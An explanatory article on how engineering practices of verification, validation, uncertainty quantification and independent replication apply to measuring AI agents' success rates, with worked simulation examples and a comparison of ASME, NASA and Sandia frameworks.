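# Verification, validation, uncertainty quantification and independent replication in the evaluation of AI agents

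## What is being checked when an AI agent is evaluated?

An AI agent is an AI model together with software that lets it act over many steps. It can open files, run programs, search the web or fill in forms, and the result of each action feeds into the next. Developers measure agents by giving them a set of tasks and counting how many they complete. These success rates guide decisions about which agent to deploy and which training method to use for the next one.

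Engineers have long had to decide whether to rely on a number produced by a computer simulation, for example of a bridge or a reactor. They do this through verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ), for which their professional societies have written standards. Experimental scientists also have a second laboratory try to replicate a result. Both methods apply to AI agents, but adapting them takes some care because people use a single success rate to support several different claims.

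### One evaluation from start to finish

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, includes an example task. The agent has to fix a program that lets people log in with an empty password field.

The agent works in an environment, in this case a computer workspace that holds a copy of the faulty program. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. It sends the model the task description and a list of tools. The model replies, usually with a request to use one of the tools, for example to read the file that handles logins. The scaffold carries out the request and sends back the result, and the exchange repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit.

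Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write one such attempt as a chain:

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

Here C₁ is the opening instructions, G_k is what the model generates at step k, R_k is what the environment returns, and ⊕ means "followed by". The full record is called the transcript. Everything earlier in the transcript influences what the model generates next, so a mistake at step 2 can cause another at step 40.

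The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent did the task. In Anthropic's example, two short test programs check that the repaired software rejects an empty password and a missing one. Other graders could check the security log for a blocked login, or use a second AI model to rate the quality of the code. A careful grader checks the state of the environment as well as what the agent wrote. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the database.

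A real test has many such tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, has 500, each a problem reported in a public Python project. An agent passes a task only if its changes make the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. A test run is one pass through all the tasks, and its score is the fraction solved. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most researchers do a single run and report that score.

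The tasks, environment, settings and grader together make up the test harness (Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness"). Much of the test harness can affect the score. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that an agent's input includes the tool interfaces and the starting state of the environment as well as the text of the task, and that a failure may come from a broken harness. Even a correct grader applies only the rule its designers wrote. For example, Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off.

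The scaffold also affects the score, sometimes greatly. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same models on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds, ten times for each combination. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% with the first scaffold and 34.4% with the second, which its developers had used to train it. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with the first and 34.9% with the second. Because an agent test measures the model and scaffold together, it makes little sense to report a model's score without naming the scaffold.

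### Three claims from one number

Suppose an agent solves 170 of 500 tasks, or 34%. People go on to say at least three different things:

- This agent scored 34% on these tasks.
- This agent would score about 34% on tasks of this kind.
- This training method produces better agents.

The claim about these 500 tasks is close to a matter of record, but it is slightly ambiguous. A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so the same agent might solve 163 tasks tomorrow. "Scored 34%" can mean the result of one run or the agent's average rate on those tasks, which a single run only estimates.

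The claim about tasks of this kind goes beyond the tasks in the test. Programmers have already fixed the 500 problems, so an agent's results on them are of interest only as evidence about similar problems, and the claim holds only if the 500 are a reasonable sample of those. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), builds its statistics around the difference between performance on the sample and performance on the larger set. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the questions in the test and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the broader universe of similar questions.

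Keller and colleagues' data came from 22 language models answering questions, not from agents, but the same distinction applies to agents. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, since the gap between them may depend on which questions the test's makers happened to include. NIST does not favor either measure but asks evaluators to state which one they are estimating, because the two need different calculations.

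The claim about the training method differs from the other claims because it concerns agents that nobody has trained yet. Training involves many random choices, such as the order in which the model sees its examples, and a number called the training seed fixes these choices. With a different seed, the same method can yield a noticeably different agent, so one trained agent is only one sample of what the method can produce. Testing that agent on ten thousand more tasks would give an excellent estimate of how good it is, but it would not show how much the method's agents differ from each other.

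### A gain of three points

Suppose a laboratory has an established method for training software-repair agents and a new one that it hopes is better. It trains one agent with each method and runs each agent once on the same 500 tasks, with the same scaffold and grader. The agent trained with the old method solves 155 tasks (31%), and the agent trained with the new method solves 170 (34%). The laboratory announces that the new method raises the success rate from 31% to 34%.

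The announcement makes a claim about the method. Other developers need that claim to hold because they will use the method to train new agents, not reuse the one that solved 170 tasks. But the laboratory has only one agent per method and one score per agent, and the scores differ by 15 tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues discuss nearly the same case, writing that a one-run improvement from 31% to 33% could be a lucky run "rather than genuine algorithmic progress". They ran finished models repeatedly and trained none themselves, so their evidence concerns luck in testing. The invented laboratory's result could also be affected by luck in training, about which its two training runs provide almost no information. The new method may well be better, but the laboratory has not yet collected the data needed to calculate whether 15 tasks is more than chance would usually produce.

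### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

The three parts of VVUQ correspond to three ways in which the laboratory's number could let it down.

Verification means checking that the code and the calculation do what they were specified to do. For a simulation, this means comparing the computer's numerical answer with the exact solution of the mathematical model, according to *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). For the laboratory, it means checking that the harness loaded the right agent each time, that the grader passed every repair it should have and no others, and that the count of 170 out of 500 is correct.

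Validation means checking against reality whether a model or test is good enough for its intended use. Engineers compare the simulation with experimental measurements. The laboratory would have to find out whether an agent that does better on these 500 tasks also does better at the repairs its customers need.

Uncertainty quantification means finding the sources of uncertainty in a result and stating their combined size. In the example, the three-point gain might shrink, grow or become a loss with a different test run, set of tasks or training seed, and the laboratory would need to say how much it could vary.

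*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as "solving the equations correctly" and validation as "solving the correct equations". A laboratory can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, its grader may score every task correctly even though the tasks don't resemble anyone's work.

Validation also depends on the context of use, which is the engineering term for the specific question and decision that a result is meant to inform. The number on which the decision depends is the quantity of interest. The National Academies' *Glossary of Terms Related to Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification* describes it as a numerical characteristic that matters to stakeholders, typically because it informs a decision. If the laboratory is deciding which method to use for its next agent,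 its quantity of interest is the average difference in success rate between agents trained by the new method and agents trained by the old one, on the kind of task the laboratory cares about, rather than 31% or 34%. The laboratory has observed that difference only once, on one set of tasks.

Readers who come from software or quality management may know "verification" and "validation" in another sense, and ASME warns that systems engineers use the words differently. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) takes its definitions from ISO 9000, the international family of quality standards. Under those definitions, a software provider verifies that an AI system meets the client's specifications, and the organisation buying the system validates that it meets the organisation's needs. Both are checks on the AI system. In VVUQ as simulation engineers practise it, the checks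 are on a computed result, and the counterpart of that result here is the agent's score. An evaluation can therefore be sound even when the agent is bad and fails every task.

The vocabulary for AI is not settled. In August 2026, NIST published a further draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, and the first item on which it invited comment was how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

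### Repetition, reproduction and independent replication

The laboratory can perform verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) on its own result. Repeating the work is a separate check, and it has three levels of strength.

In a repetition, the same team runs the same setup again. The laboratory might put both agents through the 500 tasks a second time, or train a second pair. In a reproduction, another team obtains the result with the original team's code and data. The laboratory would share its training code, agents and test harness, and outsiders would check whether they also get 31% and 34%. In an independent replication, another team obtains the result with its own implementation, runs and analysis. That team would build the new training method from the published description, train its own agents by both methods and test them itself. The difference between reproduction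 and independent replication matters most when the original work contains a hidden mistake. If the laboratory's grader wrongly accepts some broken repairs, a reproduction that uses the same grader will contain the same error.

Professional bodies have used "reproduction" and "replication" with opposite meanings. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traces the phrase "reproducible research" to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who from about 1990 required his students to leave their work so that a colleague could rebuild every figure with a single command. Epidemiologists later reserved "replication" for work by independent investigators using their own data. In 2009 a machine learning workshop paper swapped the meanings of the two words, and others followed. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, adopted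 the swapped meanings for the badges it prints on papers whose results other people have checked.

ACM later swapped the two definitions to match the rest of science, in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). "Reproduced" now means that a different team got the result with the authors' own materials, and "replicated" that a different team got it with materials developed independently. Badges issued up to 14 May 2020 fall under the old version. ACM's archived page for that version, *Artifact Review and Badging*, is inconsistent. After a revision in August 2020, its list of terms defines reproducibility as using the authors' own materials, but its "Results Reproduced" badge requires that the result was obtained without them.

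*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), from the US National Academies, uses the two terms as ACM now does. Reproducibility means consistent results from the same data, code and methods, and replicability means consistent results across studies that each obtained their own data. The committee accepted that the original investigators could carry out a replication themselves, so the word "independent" is useful when outsiders do it. Measurement science differs again, and *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) quotes a chemistry textbook in which "reproducibility" is the precision of one method across different laboratories, staff and equipment. The only remedy Barba found for these conflicting usages was to define the terms each time, and anyone reading that an AI result "has been replicated" should look for the definition before relying on the claim.

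The National Academies expect that a reproduction will often match the original almost bit for bit. An outside team can achieve this by recounting the laboratory's stored transcripts. If it runs the agents again, it will probably get slightly different scores, even with identical code, so the two teams need to agree beforehand on how large a difference to accept. The invented laboratory's case shows why this limit needs care. Scores of 32% and 33% would each be within one point of the original, but the gain would have fallen from three points to one.

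## What do the engineering guidelines for simulations require?

Engineers use simulations because a real test may be slow, expensive or impossible. Simulations have been important in engineering analysis since at least the 1960s, according to the trade magazine Machine Design, but ASME formed its committee on verification and validation only in 2001. The committee began with one guide for solid mechanics, the study of how structures bend and break. ASME's March 2026 portfolio also covers fluid flow, nuclear plants, medical devices and manufacturing.

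NASA, the US space agency, wrote its own rules after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. It first issued them as a full standard in 2008, and the current version is the *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), numbered NASA-STD-7009B. In the accompanying handbook, NASA (2026) explains why it depends on models more than most industries do. Makers of commercial aircraft can spend many hours on flight tests, but NASA often builds one-of-a-kind systems that it can barely test in the environment where they will work.

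*Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) argues that a large analysis survives harsh scrutiny only if the team has checked the software, the numerical error, the agreement with experiment and the uncertainties. People often trust a simulation because it contains more detailed physics than a rival's or because an excellent scientist produced it, but the paper argues that neither reason is enough. Its argument draws on the experience of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, with large risk studies of nuclear reactors and underground waste stores.

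To illustrate such checks, suppose a company makes power electronics for trains and cools them with liquid flowing through a metal plate underneath. The company simulates the coolant flow and heat transfer before it commits to a design.

### Stating the question

The company first defines the context of use, which is deciding whether to approve the plate for trains that run in hot climates. That decision depends on two quantities of interest: the peak temperature of the electronics, which must stay below 120 °C, and the loss of coolant pressure across the plate, which determines how large a pump the train needs.

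According to the US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a VVUQ analysis is well defined only once the quantities of interest are defined. A model may reproduce the large-scale behaviour of a system but miss small-scale details. The company's model could therefore predict the pressure loss accurately enough, but not a hot spot a few millimetres wide.

NASA requires a written record of the intended use, including the decisions that the results will inform. It also requires acceptance criteria for verification, validation, uncertainty and sensitivity. For example, the company might need the peak temperature to be accurate to within 5 °C. It should set this criterion before running any simulations, because a team that has already seen its results can usually find a criterion that those results meet.

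### Checking the code against known answers

The simulation code divides the plate and the coolant into a grid of small cells and approximately solves the equations for flow and heat in each cell. To verify the code, engineers usually run it on problems whose answers they already know.

Some simple problems have an exact formula for the answer, but they rarely exercise all of a complicated code. Engineers therefore also use manufactured solutions, in which they choose the answer first and work backwards to the problem. For example, the steady temperature u along a heated rod of length 1 obeys, in suitable units,

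−u″(x) = f(x)

where f is the heat supplied at each point. The engineer picks an answer, say u(x) = sin(πx), and differentiates it twice, which gives f(x) = π² sin(πx). The engineer then gives the code this f, holds both ends of the rod at zero and checks whether the code returns sin(πx). Nobody needs to be able to build such a heater, since the test concerns only the solving of the equation.

Oberkampf and colleagues rank manufactured solutions as the most accurate known answers, ahead of exact formulas and high-precision numerical solutions. They also want engineers to check how fast the error shrinks as the cells get smaller. If halving the cell size should in theory cut the error to a quarter but only cuts it in half, the code probably contains a mistake, even if the answer looks close.

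The National Research Council advises testing the smallest parts of the code first, then larger combinations, and using regression tests, which rerun old problems after each change. Comparing two programs helps to find errors early on, but the Council warns against relying on their agreement, because two programs can agree when they share a mistake.

### Estimating the numerical error

Correct code still gives approximate answers, and nobody knows the exact answer for the company's plate. The engineer can estimate the error in the computed answer by solving the same problem on several grids.

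Suppose the computed pressure loss is 0.920 bar on a coarse grid, 0.960 bar when the cells are half as wide and 0.970 bar when they are half as wide again. If h is the width of the smallest cells, and the grids are fine enough, the results follow

f(h) ≈ f₀ + C·hᵖ

where f₀ is the answer on an infinitely fine grid, C is a constant and p is the order of accuracy, which describes how fast the error shrinks. Subtracting one result from the next removes the unknown f₀:

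0.960 − 0.920 = 0.040

0.970 − 0.960 = 0.010

Each halving of the cells divides the error by 2ᵖ, so it divides these differences by 2ᵖ as well. Here 2ᵖ = 0.040 / 0.010 = 4, and the observed order is p = 2. The error that remains on the finest grid is then about

0.010 / (2² − 1) ≈ 0.0033

This gives an f₀ of about 0.9733 bar. The method, called Richardson extrapolation, can also estimate errors caused by the size of the time steps.

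The estimate depends on the formula being right. Three results cannot test that, because the formula has three unknowns and will fit almost any three results that converge steadily. If the observed order matches the method's theoretical order, that is some evidence for the formula. A fourth grid would be a better test. If the formula holds, halving the cell size again should give about 0.9725 bar.

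The company has to repeat the error estimate for the peak temperature, because the same grid affects different quantities of interest differently. The National Research Council considers it risky to reuse an error estimate from a similar problem. Ideally, the engineer refines the grid until the numerical error is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Oberkampf and colleagues include human error among the problems to check for at this stage. A large analysis may use dozens of geometry files, hundreds of materials and thousands of welds or fasteners, and even careful people enter some of them incorrectly. NASA describes a simple precaution in which the software writes every input to a log file so that someone can compare the log with what the team meant to enter. At the highest of Sandia's levels, someone else independently reproduces the important simulations.

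### Comparing with fresh experiments

Validation needs measurements, but a team may also use measurements to calibrate the simulation. For example, if the company doesn't know how well heat passes from the electronics into the plate, it may adjust that number until the simulation matches a bench test. Agreement with the same bench test is then weak evidence that the simulation is accurate, because the company adjusted the simulation to match it. The National Research Council recommends holdout tests, in which the team sets some measurements aside, predicts them with a stated uncertainty, and only then compares the predictions with the measurements.

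ASME's standard for fluid flow and heat transfer, VVUQ 20, provides a way to do the comparison with numbers. ASME describes it as a method for quantifying accuracy for one variable at one validation point, taking account of errors in both the simulation and the data. Suppose the simulation gives a peak temperature of S = 104 °C for a new bench test and the measured value is D = 100 °C. The comparison error is

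E = S − D = 4 °C

The model's physics may not be to blame for all of this. The grid introduces some error, the engineer knows inputs such as the coolant flow only approximately, and the thermometer is imperfect. Let the uncertainties from these sources be u_num = 1, u_input = 2 and u_D = 2 °C. If they are independent, they combine as

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²) = √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 °C

Adding the uncertainties directly would give 5 °C, but independent errors partly cancel, so the square root of the sum of their squares is a better estimate. The model's own error then lies roughly within E ± u_val, or between 1 and 7 °C.

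If each u is one standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, the range has about a 68% chance of containing the model error. Doubling u_val raises the chance to about 95% and widens the range to −2 to 10 °C. The model probably predicts temperatures that are too high, but this one comparison can't rule out a model error of zero. It also can't show whether the model meets the company's 5 °C criterion, because 5 °C falls inside both ranges.

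The quality of the experiment matters as much as that of the simulation. With a poor thermometer (u_D = 10 °C), u_val would be just over 10 °C and the model error could lie anywhere between about −6 and 14 °C, yet a crude comparison would make this look like a success. NASA's minimum condition for a favourable comparison is that the uncertainty intervals of the simulation and the data overlap. In the original example they barely do, with the simulation at 104 ± 2.2 °C and the measurement at 100 ± 2 °C. A worse thermometer would widen the overlap without improving the model, so overlap means little unless the measurements are precise enough for the decision.

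The sum of squares also fails when errors share a cause, such as a badly calibrated flow meter that affects every test. ASME's supplement VVUQ 20.1 combines several measurements into one assessment and accounts for shared uncertainties.

Even a good result applies directly only to conditions like those of the test. The company tested its plate in a laboratory at 20 °C, but the trains will run at 45 °C. Oberkampf and colleagues separate three questions that people often combine under "validation": how closely the model matches the experiments, what it predicts for the conditions of actual use, and whether it is accurate enough under those conditions.

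One way to judge whether a validation result applies to a new case is to describe each experiment by its main features, such as coolant flow and air temperature, and check whether the new case lies among the tested ones. The National Research Council uses a dropped ball to show why choosing the features is difficult. A short list, such as the ball's radius and density and the height of the drop, may omit a feature that matters, such as surface texture. But if the engineer lists everything, including humidity, wind and spin, almost any new drop lies outside the tested range. The committee concludes that mathematics alone can't determine whether the result applies and that someone who knows the subject has to judge.

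### Combining the uncertainties

Engineers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is variation in the system itself, such as the weather on the day a train runs. More data can improve estimates of this variation but will not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which measurement can reduce. For example, engineers who don't know the conductivity of a thermal paste could measure it.

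The distinction affects what a probability means. Suppose the analysis gives a 10% chance that the electronics will overheat. If the uncertainty comes from the weather, every train will overheat on about one day in ten. If it comes from the unmeasured paste, there is a 90% chance that no train will ever overheat and a 10% chance that they all will. A larger pump might solve the first problem, while a cheap measurement of the paste might resolve the second.

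An engineer can combine the uncertainties with the Monte Carlo method, which runs the simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs. To keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate, the engineer fixes one plausible value for the paste, runs the model over many days of weather, and then repeats the process with other paste values. This gives one probability for each paste value instead of a single combined probability.

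The total also has to include flaws in the mathematical model and errors in the computation. The National Research Council advises teams to write down the assumptions behind the estimate and any source of uncertainty they left out, with the reason. It also recommends a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the answer changes when each input or assumption changes. If the peak temperature hardly depends on the paste, the company doesn't need to measure the paste.

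NASA lets a team reporting to decision makers give a numerical uncertainty, describe the uncertainty in words or state clearly that it has no estimate. Under this rule, the laboratory that announced a gain from 31% to 34% would have had to at least say that it had no estimate of the uncertainty.

### Recording the limits

A simulation will usually produce a number even under conditions for which nobody has checked it. NASA therefore requires teams to stay within the simulation's permitted uses and its verified and validated range, or else attach a warning to the results. In the warning, they must state which limit they exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences. The company could still simulate a 45 °C day, but under NASA's rules it would have to report that its experiments stopped at 20 °C.

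The team must also tell decision makers which acceptance criteria the model failed to meet, which assumptions the team violated and which defects it has not fixed. NASA recommends but does not require including dissenting technical opinions. The National Research Council adds that reports to decision makers should use plain language, because the everyday meanings of "verification" and "validation" can make a model's results sound more certain than they are.

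### How much checking is enough?

All of this takes time and money, and an early sketch of a cooling plate warrants less effort than the final approval. ASME's standard for medical devices, VVUQ 40, ties the required credibility to how heavily a decision relies on the model and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The engineer then judges whether the completed checks are relevant and adequate for that level of risk.

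VVUQ 40.1 (ASME, 2026) is a worked example about the tibial tray, a component of an artificial knee. Its model simulates a standard fatigue test, in which a machine loads the tray repeatedly, to identify the worst-case size for physical testing. The model therefore influences which size is tested. If it is wrong, the manufacturer may test a stronger size and miss a weakness in another. That would be serious, but the risk is narrower than if the model replaced the physical test altogether.

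According to NASA, ASME adapted several of NASA's concepts for this standard. NASA's own standard grades influence from 1 (negligible) to 5 (controlling) and consequence from I (negligible) to V (catastrophic), which gives a grid of 25 boxes. Models in the six red boxes are clear candidates for following the whole NASA standard. Managers and NASA's technical authority decide whether models in the nine yellow boxes should follow it. There is no strong pressure to follow it for models in the ten green boxes.

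Suppose overheating would cause a moderate loss of money. If the simulation is the company's only evidence, its influence is controlling and the box is red. The same code and predicted temperature have negligible influence, and the box is green, if the company also has ample measurements from real plates on real trains. If people could die, even a model with negligible influence falls in a yellow box.

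A team that wants to save effort has an incentive to describe its simulation as merely supporting evidence. NASA's scale makes this difficult for a team without other evidence, such as flight or test data from the real system, because it defines a simulation's influence by what other evidence is available.

### Three frameworks compared

The National Research Council, NASA and Sandia agree on most of the steps above and that higher stakes call for more effort. They differ mainly in what they give engineers to use.

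The National Research Council's report offers principles and best practices that describe what a sound analysis should achieve, but it doesn't provide a procedure or a scoring system. Its committee covered only the mathematical side of VVUQ and thought it premature to name one best set of methods, because different fields had found different methods useful.

NASA's standard covers the whole life of a model, from planning to retirement, and contains 43 requirements, many of which concern keeping records. Teams also grade their work on a scale that NASA illustrates with levels from 0 to 4. They grade five factors in how they built the model, including verification, validation and the origin of the data, and six in how they used it, including the uncertainty of the results and whether small changes to the inputs alter them. For validation, level 1 means that the concept behind the model is sound,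 level 2 that the results compare well with data from a similar system, and level 4 that they compare well with the real system across its whole operating range.

Sandia's predictive capability maturity model is narrower and concentrates on simulations that solve physical equations. It scores six elements from 0 to 3: representation of the system's geometry, the physics, code verification, solution verification (estimating numerical error), validation, and uncertainty quantification with sensitivity analysis. For code verification, a team at level 0 relies on its own judgment. At level 1, the team regularly tests the software and compares a few results with known answers. At level 2, it also formally tests some features. At level 3, it has rigorously tested every important algorithm and feature, and independent reviewers have examined the work.

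Combining the scores from either system into a single grade can mislead. Oberkampf and colleagues give an example with the scores 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The average of about 0.8 hides that two elements have had little or no formal assessment. They recommend against combining scores, but if managers insist, they would report the minimum and maximum alongside the average. NASA also advises against combining its factors.

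A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate prediction. Oberkampf and colleagues imagine a team that has ignored uncertainty and then discovers that variation in weld strength has a large effect on its results. Its score for uncertainty rises from 0 to 1. The predictions are no more accurate, but the decision maker now knows about the welds. *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues) describes the later version as a tool for eliciting expert judgment, which seems the right way to read the scores.

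The case for these frameworks rests largely on experience and professional judgment. To defend the worksheet in its handbook, NASA cites research on aviation checklists and a study that associated surgical checklists with fewer deaths and complications. This is reasonable support for using a checklist, but it comes from other fields and doesn't show how much any particular step improves decisions based on simulations.

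### Which documents are binding?

None of these guidelines is binding on engineers in general. The National Research Council's report is advisory, and Sandia's model is an assessment method that does not determine whether a simulation meets its requirements.

ASME's simulation standards are voluntary unless a contract or a regulator makes them compulsory, and ASME itself describes them as a suite of guidance documents. ASME's *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022), known as VVUQ 1, is an American National Standard, but its opening pages state that ASME does not certify or endorse any device or activity. A company that follows it therefore cannot claim ASME's approval for its simulation. ASME promotes VVUQ 40 as support for submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, but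 that alone does not oblige a manufacturer to use it.

NASA's standard is compulsory when a directive for a programme, project or office cites it, and it applies to contractors only to the extent that their contracts require. Otherwise, NASA strongly recommends it for models that support critical decisions. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A project may modify requirements if the technical authority approves, and must explain any that it does not meet.

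Where the standard is compulsory, teams must verify and validate their models, but NASA does not set the level they have to reach on its scales. They must record the results of any technical reviews they hold, but they don't have to hold any. A project with a low score can therefore comply as long as it reports the score and how far it falls short of the project's own thresholds. Decision makers then know how weak the evidence is and can decide whether to act on it.

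### The machine-learning subcommittee

ASME has a subcommittee for machine learning, VVUQ 70, but the March 2026 portfolio lists no published standard from it. The group remains active, with a four-hour session titled "VVUQ for AI/ML Models" on ASME's *In-Person Committee Meeting Schedule* for May 2026.

The subcommittee has shifted its priorities towards a framework for assessing the credibility of machine-learning models. Its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes this direction in an undated talk abstract, *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. Kaizer proposes to start with axioms, basic statements that must be true of any credible model, and to assess whether each can reasonably be shown to hold. He argues that existing frameworks rely heavily on past experience and may therefore miss kinds of error that nobody has met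 before. He treats physics-based models as a special case of models built from data, one in which engineers know more than they could learn from the data alone.

Kaizer limits the proposal to models that predict physical values, such as a temperature or a pressure, so it would not cover an agent that repairs software. In its 2026 handbook, NASA similarly extends the standard to AI models that predict how a real system will respond but considers it less applicable to chatbots.

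## How do these guidelines apply to agents that learn?

When evaluators apply the engineering guidelines to agents, the closest match to the simulation is the test harness, because it stands in for real use. For the invented laboratory, real use is the repair work its customers need. The agent's score corresponds to the computed output, such as the cooling plate's peak temperature. A statement about deployment, such as "this agent will fix about a third of our customers' bugs", corresponds to the prediction.

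The match is imperfect because an agent test uses the actual agent and only its surroundings are artificial, whereas a computer model of a cooling plate contains no plate. In that respect, an agent test is more like the company's bench test. The laboratory therefore doesn't have to model how its agent works, but it does have to show that the tasks, tools and grader are enough like real work.

| Step | Simulated cooling plate | Software-repair agent |
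|---|---|---|
| State the question | Decide whether to approve the plate for hot climates, based on peak temperature | Decide which training method to use, based on the average difference in success rate on customers' repairs |
| Verify the code | Solve problems with known answers | Score repairs already known to be good or bad, and test the training code on simple problems |
| Estimate the numerical error | Refine the grid and extrapolate | No direct equivalent |
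| Calibrate | Adjust the heat transfer to match a bench test | Choose prompts and settings on a separate set of tasks |
| Validate | Predict new measurements, then compare | Compare scores with results on real repairs that played no part in training or tuning |
| Quantify uncertainty | Vary the weather and the unknown properties of materials | Vary the test run, the tasks and the training seed |
| Test sensitivity | Find which inputs change the temperature most | Reword instructions and change the tools, scaffold or step limit |
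| Record the limits | Report that experiments stopped at 20 °C | Report which languages, kinds of project and tools the tasks covered |
| Keep the evidence current | Repeat checks after a change to the design or code | Repeat checks after further training or a change to the model, scaffold or tools |

### What carries over from machine learning in physics

Jakeman and colleagues adapted verification and validation to machine-learning models of physical systems. Such a model might learn from a slow simulation to produce similar answers much faster. Of their 16 recommendations, four cover defining the problem, two cover verification, three cover validation, and seven cover documentation, testing and comparison throughout the work. They wrote these for models that predict physical quantities, so applying them to agents extends them beyond their original scope.

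One example in the guidelines is a neural network that predicts how fast the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland flows, given the ice thickness and the friction beneath it. The guidelines ask modellers to specify four sets of conditions, or domains. In the verification domain, modellers check the model on simple cases with known solutions. In the calibration domain, they adjust the unknown friction until the model matches measured surface speeds. In the validation domain, they check whether the adjusted model predicts recent movement of the grounding line, where the ice begins to float. In the application domain, they forecast the change in the glacier's mass by 2100. The processes become more complex and the data scarcer with each domain, so there is less direct evidence for this forecast than for the earlier results, even though it is the most important.

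The laboratory could divide its work the same way. It could verify the harness on small repairs with known outcomes, choose prompts and settings on a second set of tasks, and validate the result on recent repairs from customers. The application domain would be next year's repairs, including some to code that nobody has written yet.

Training sets the network's internal weights, whereas calibration in this sense leaves them alone and changes an input, which for the glacier model is the friction. A laboratory does something similar when it keeps a trained agent fixed and tries different prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this capability elicitation. It describes tuning on the data used for the final result as one of the most common and consequential mistakes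 in elicitation. It suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap.

For 500 tasks, that might mean 5, 375 and 120. A three-point gain on 120 tasks is a difference of fewer than four tasks, so the laboratory's score would be fairer but less precise. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks usually matters more. A laboratory that fixed its prompts and settings beforehand could use all 500 tasks for the final score.

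Jakeman and colleagues distinguish validation in the VVUQ sense from what machine-learning researchers call "cross-validation", which means estimating accuracy on data like the training data. An agent could do well on unseen tasks from public Python projects and still be a poor choice for a bank's private code in another language.

Sensitivity testing applies to agents that learn almost unchanged. The same recommendations include repeating the training with different random seeds, starting points and samples of training data, and reporting how much the error varies. The laboratory did only one training run per method, so it could not report this variation.

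The laboratory should also document how it chose its hyperparameters, the settings, such as network size, that developers fix before training. If it spent three months tuning its new method and left the old one as it was, the extra tuning might explain the three points. Jakeman and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 highly cited environmental papers, in which only 19.6% used a formal search for these settings and another 25.7% used trial and error. They also cite McGreivy and Hakim, who found that 79% of 76 machine-learning papers on fluid equations claimed to beat standard methods but compared against weak baselines.

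### Where the analogy breaks down

Engineers can check whether a simulation solves its equations correctly because the equations exist independently of the code. An agent has no governing equations. Many sequences of actions can repair the same program, and nothing specifies the correct next step. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) similarly describes goals such as "escalate appropriately" as incomplete and dependent on context.

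Verification is still possible for the parts that have a clear specification, including the harness, the scoring and the training code. For learned models, Jakeman and colleagues suggest a test similar to the manufactured solution, which is to generate artificial data from a randomly chosen model, train on those data, and check whether training recovers that model. The laboratory could similarly test its training code on a toy task whose best strategy it already knows.

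Testing an agent's parts gives less assurance about the whole than testing a simulation's parts does. Mirto and colleagues argue that agents often fail because of how planning, memory, tools and users interact, even when each component works. They consider ordinary software tests necessary but also want evidence from complete attempts at a task.

Grid refinement has no good equivalent either. Jakeman and colleagues explain that similar tests are difficult even for neural networks that model physics. Theory rarely gives the rate at which the error should shrink, no general procedure exists for enlarging a network as the data grow, and training may settle on a poor solution so that the error stops falling. Jakeman and colleagues still advise researchers to try such tests and report the results.

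A further problem with agents is that changing the step limit changes the quantity being measured. Suppose an agent solves 34% of its tasks when allowed 50 steps, 38% with 100 steps and 39% with 200. The gains shrink by a factor of four, just as the differences in coolant pressure did, and Richardson extrapolation would give a limiting value of about 39.3%. That value at most suggests what the agent could do with unlimited steps, while 34% is an estimate of what it can do in 50. Running more tasks predictably reduces random error, but it doesn't make the harness more like real work.

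A score applies only to the version of the agent that was tested, with the scaffold and tools it used. If the laboratory trains the agent for another week, the 34% is the earlier version's score. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that redesigns a battery's cooling plate. The agent changes the plate's geometry, but the simulation's input may still refer to the old geometry. The simulation can then run normally and produce a well-formed report about the wrong plate. The paper's framework treats a past pass as a historical fact and requires a separate decision about whether it still applies after an upgrade or when the context of use widens. Wang, Liu and colleagues have tested only selected parts of the framework in prototypes, so it is a reasoned design without much evidence yet from industrial use.

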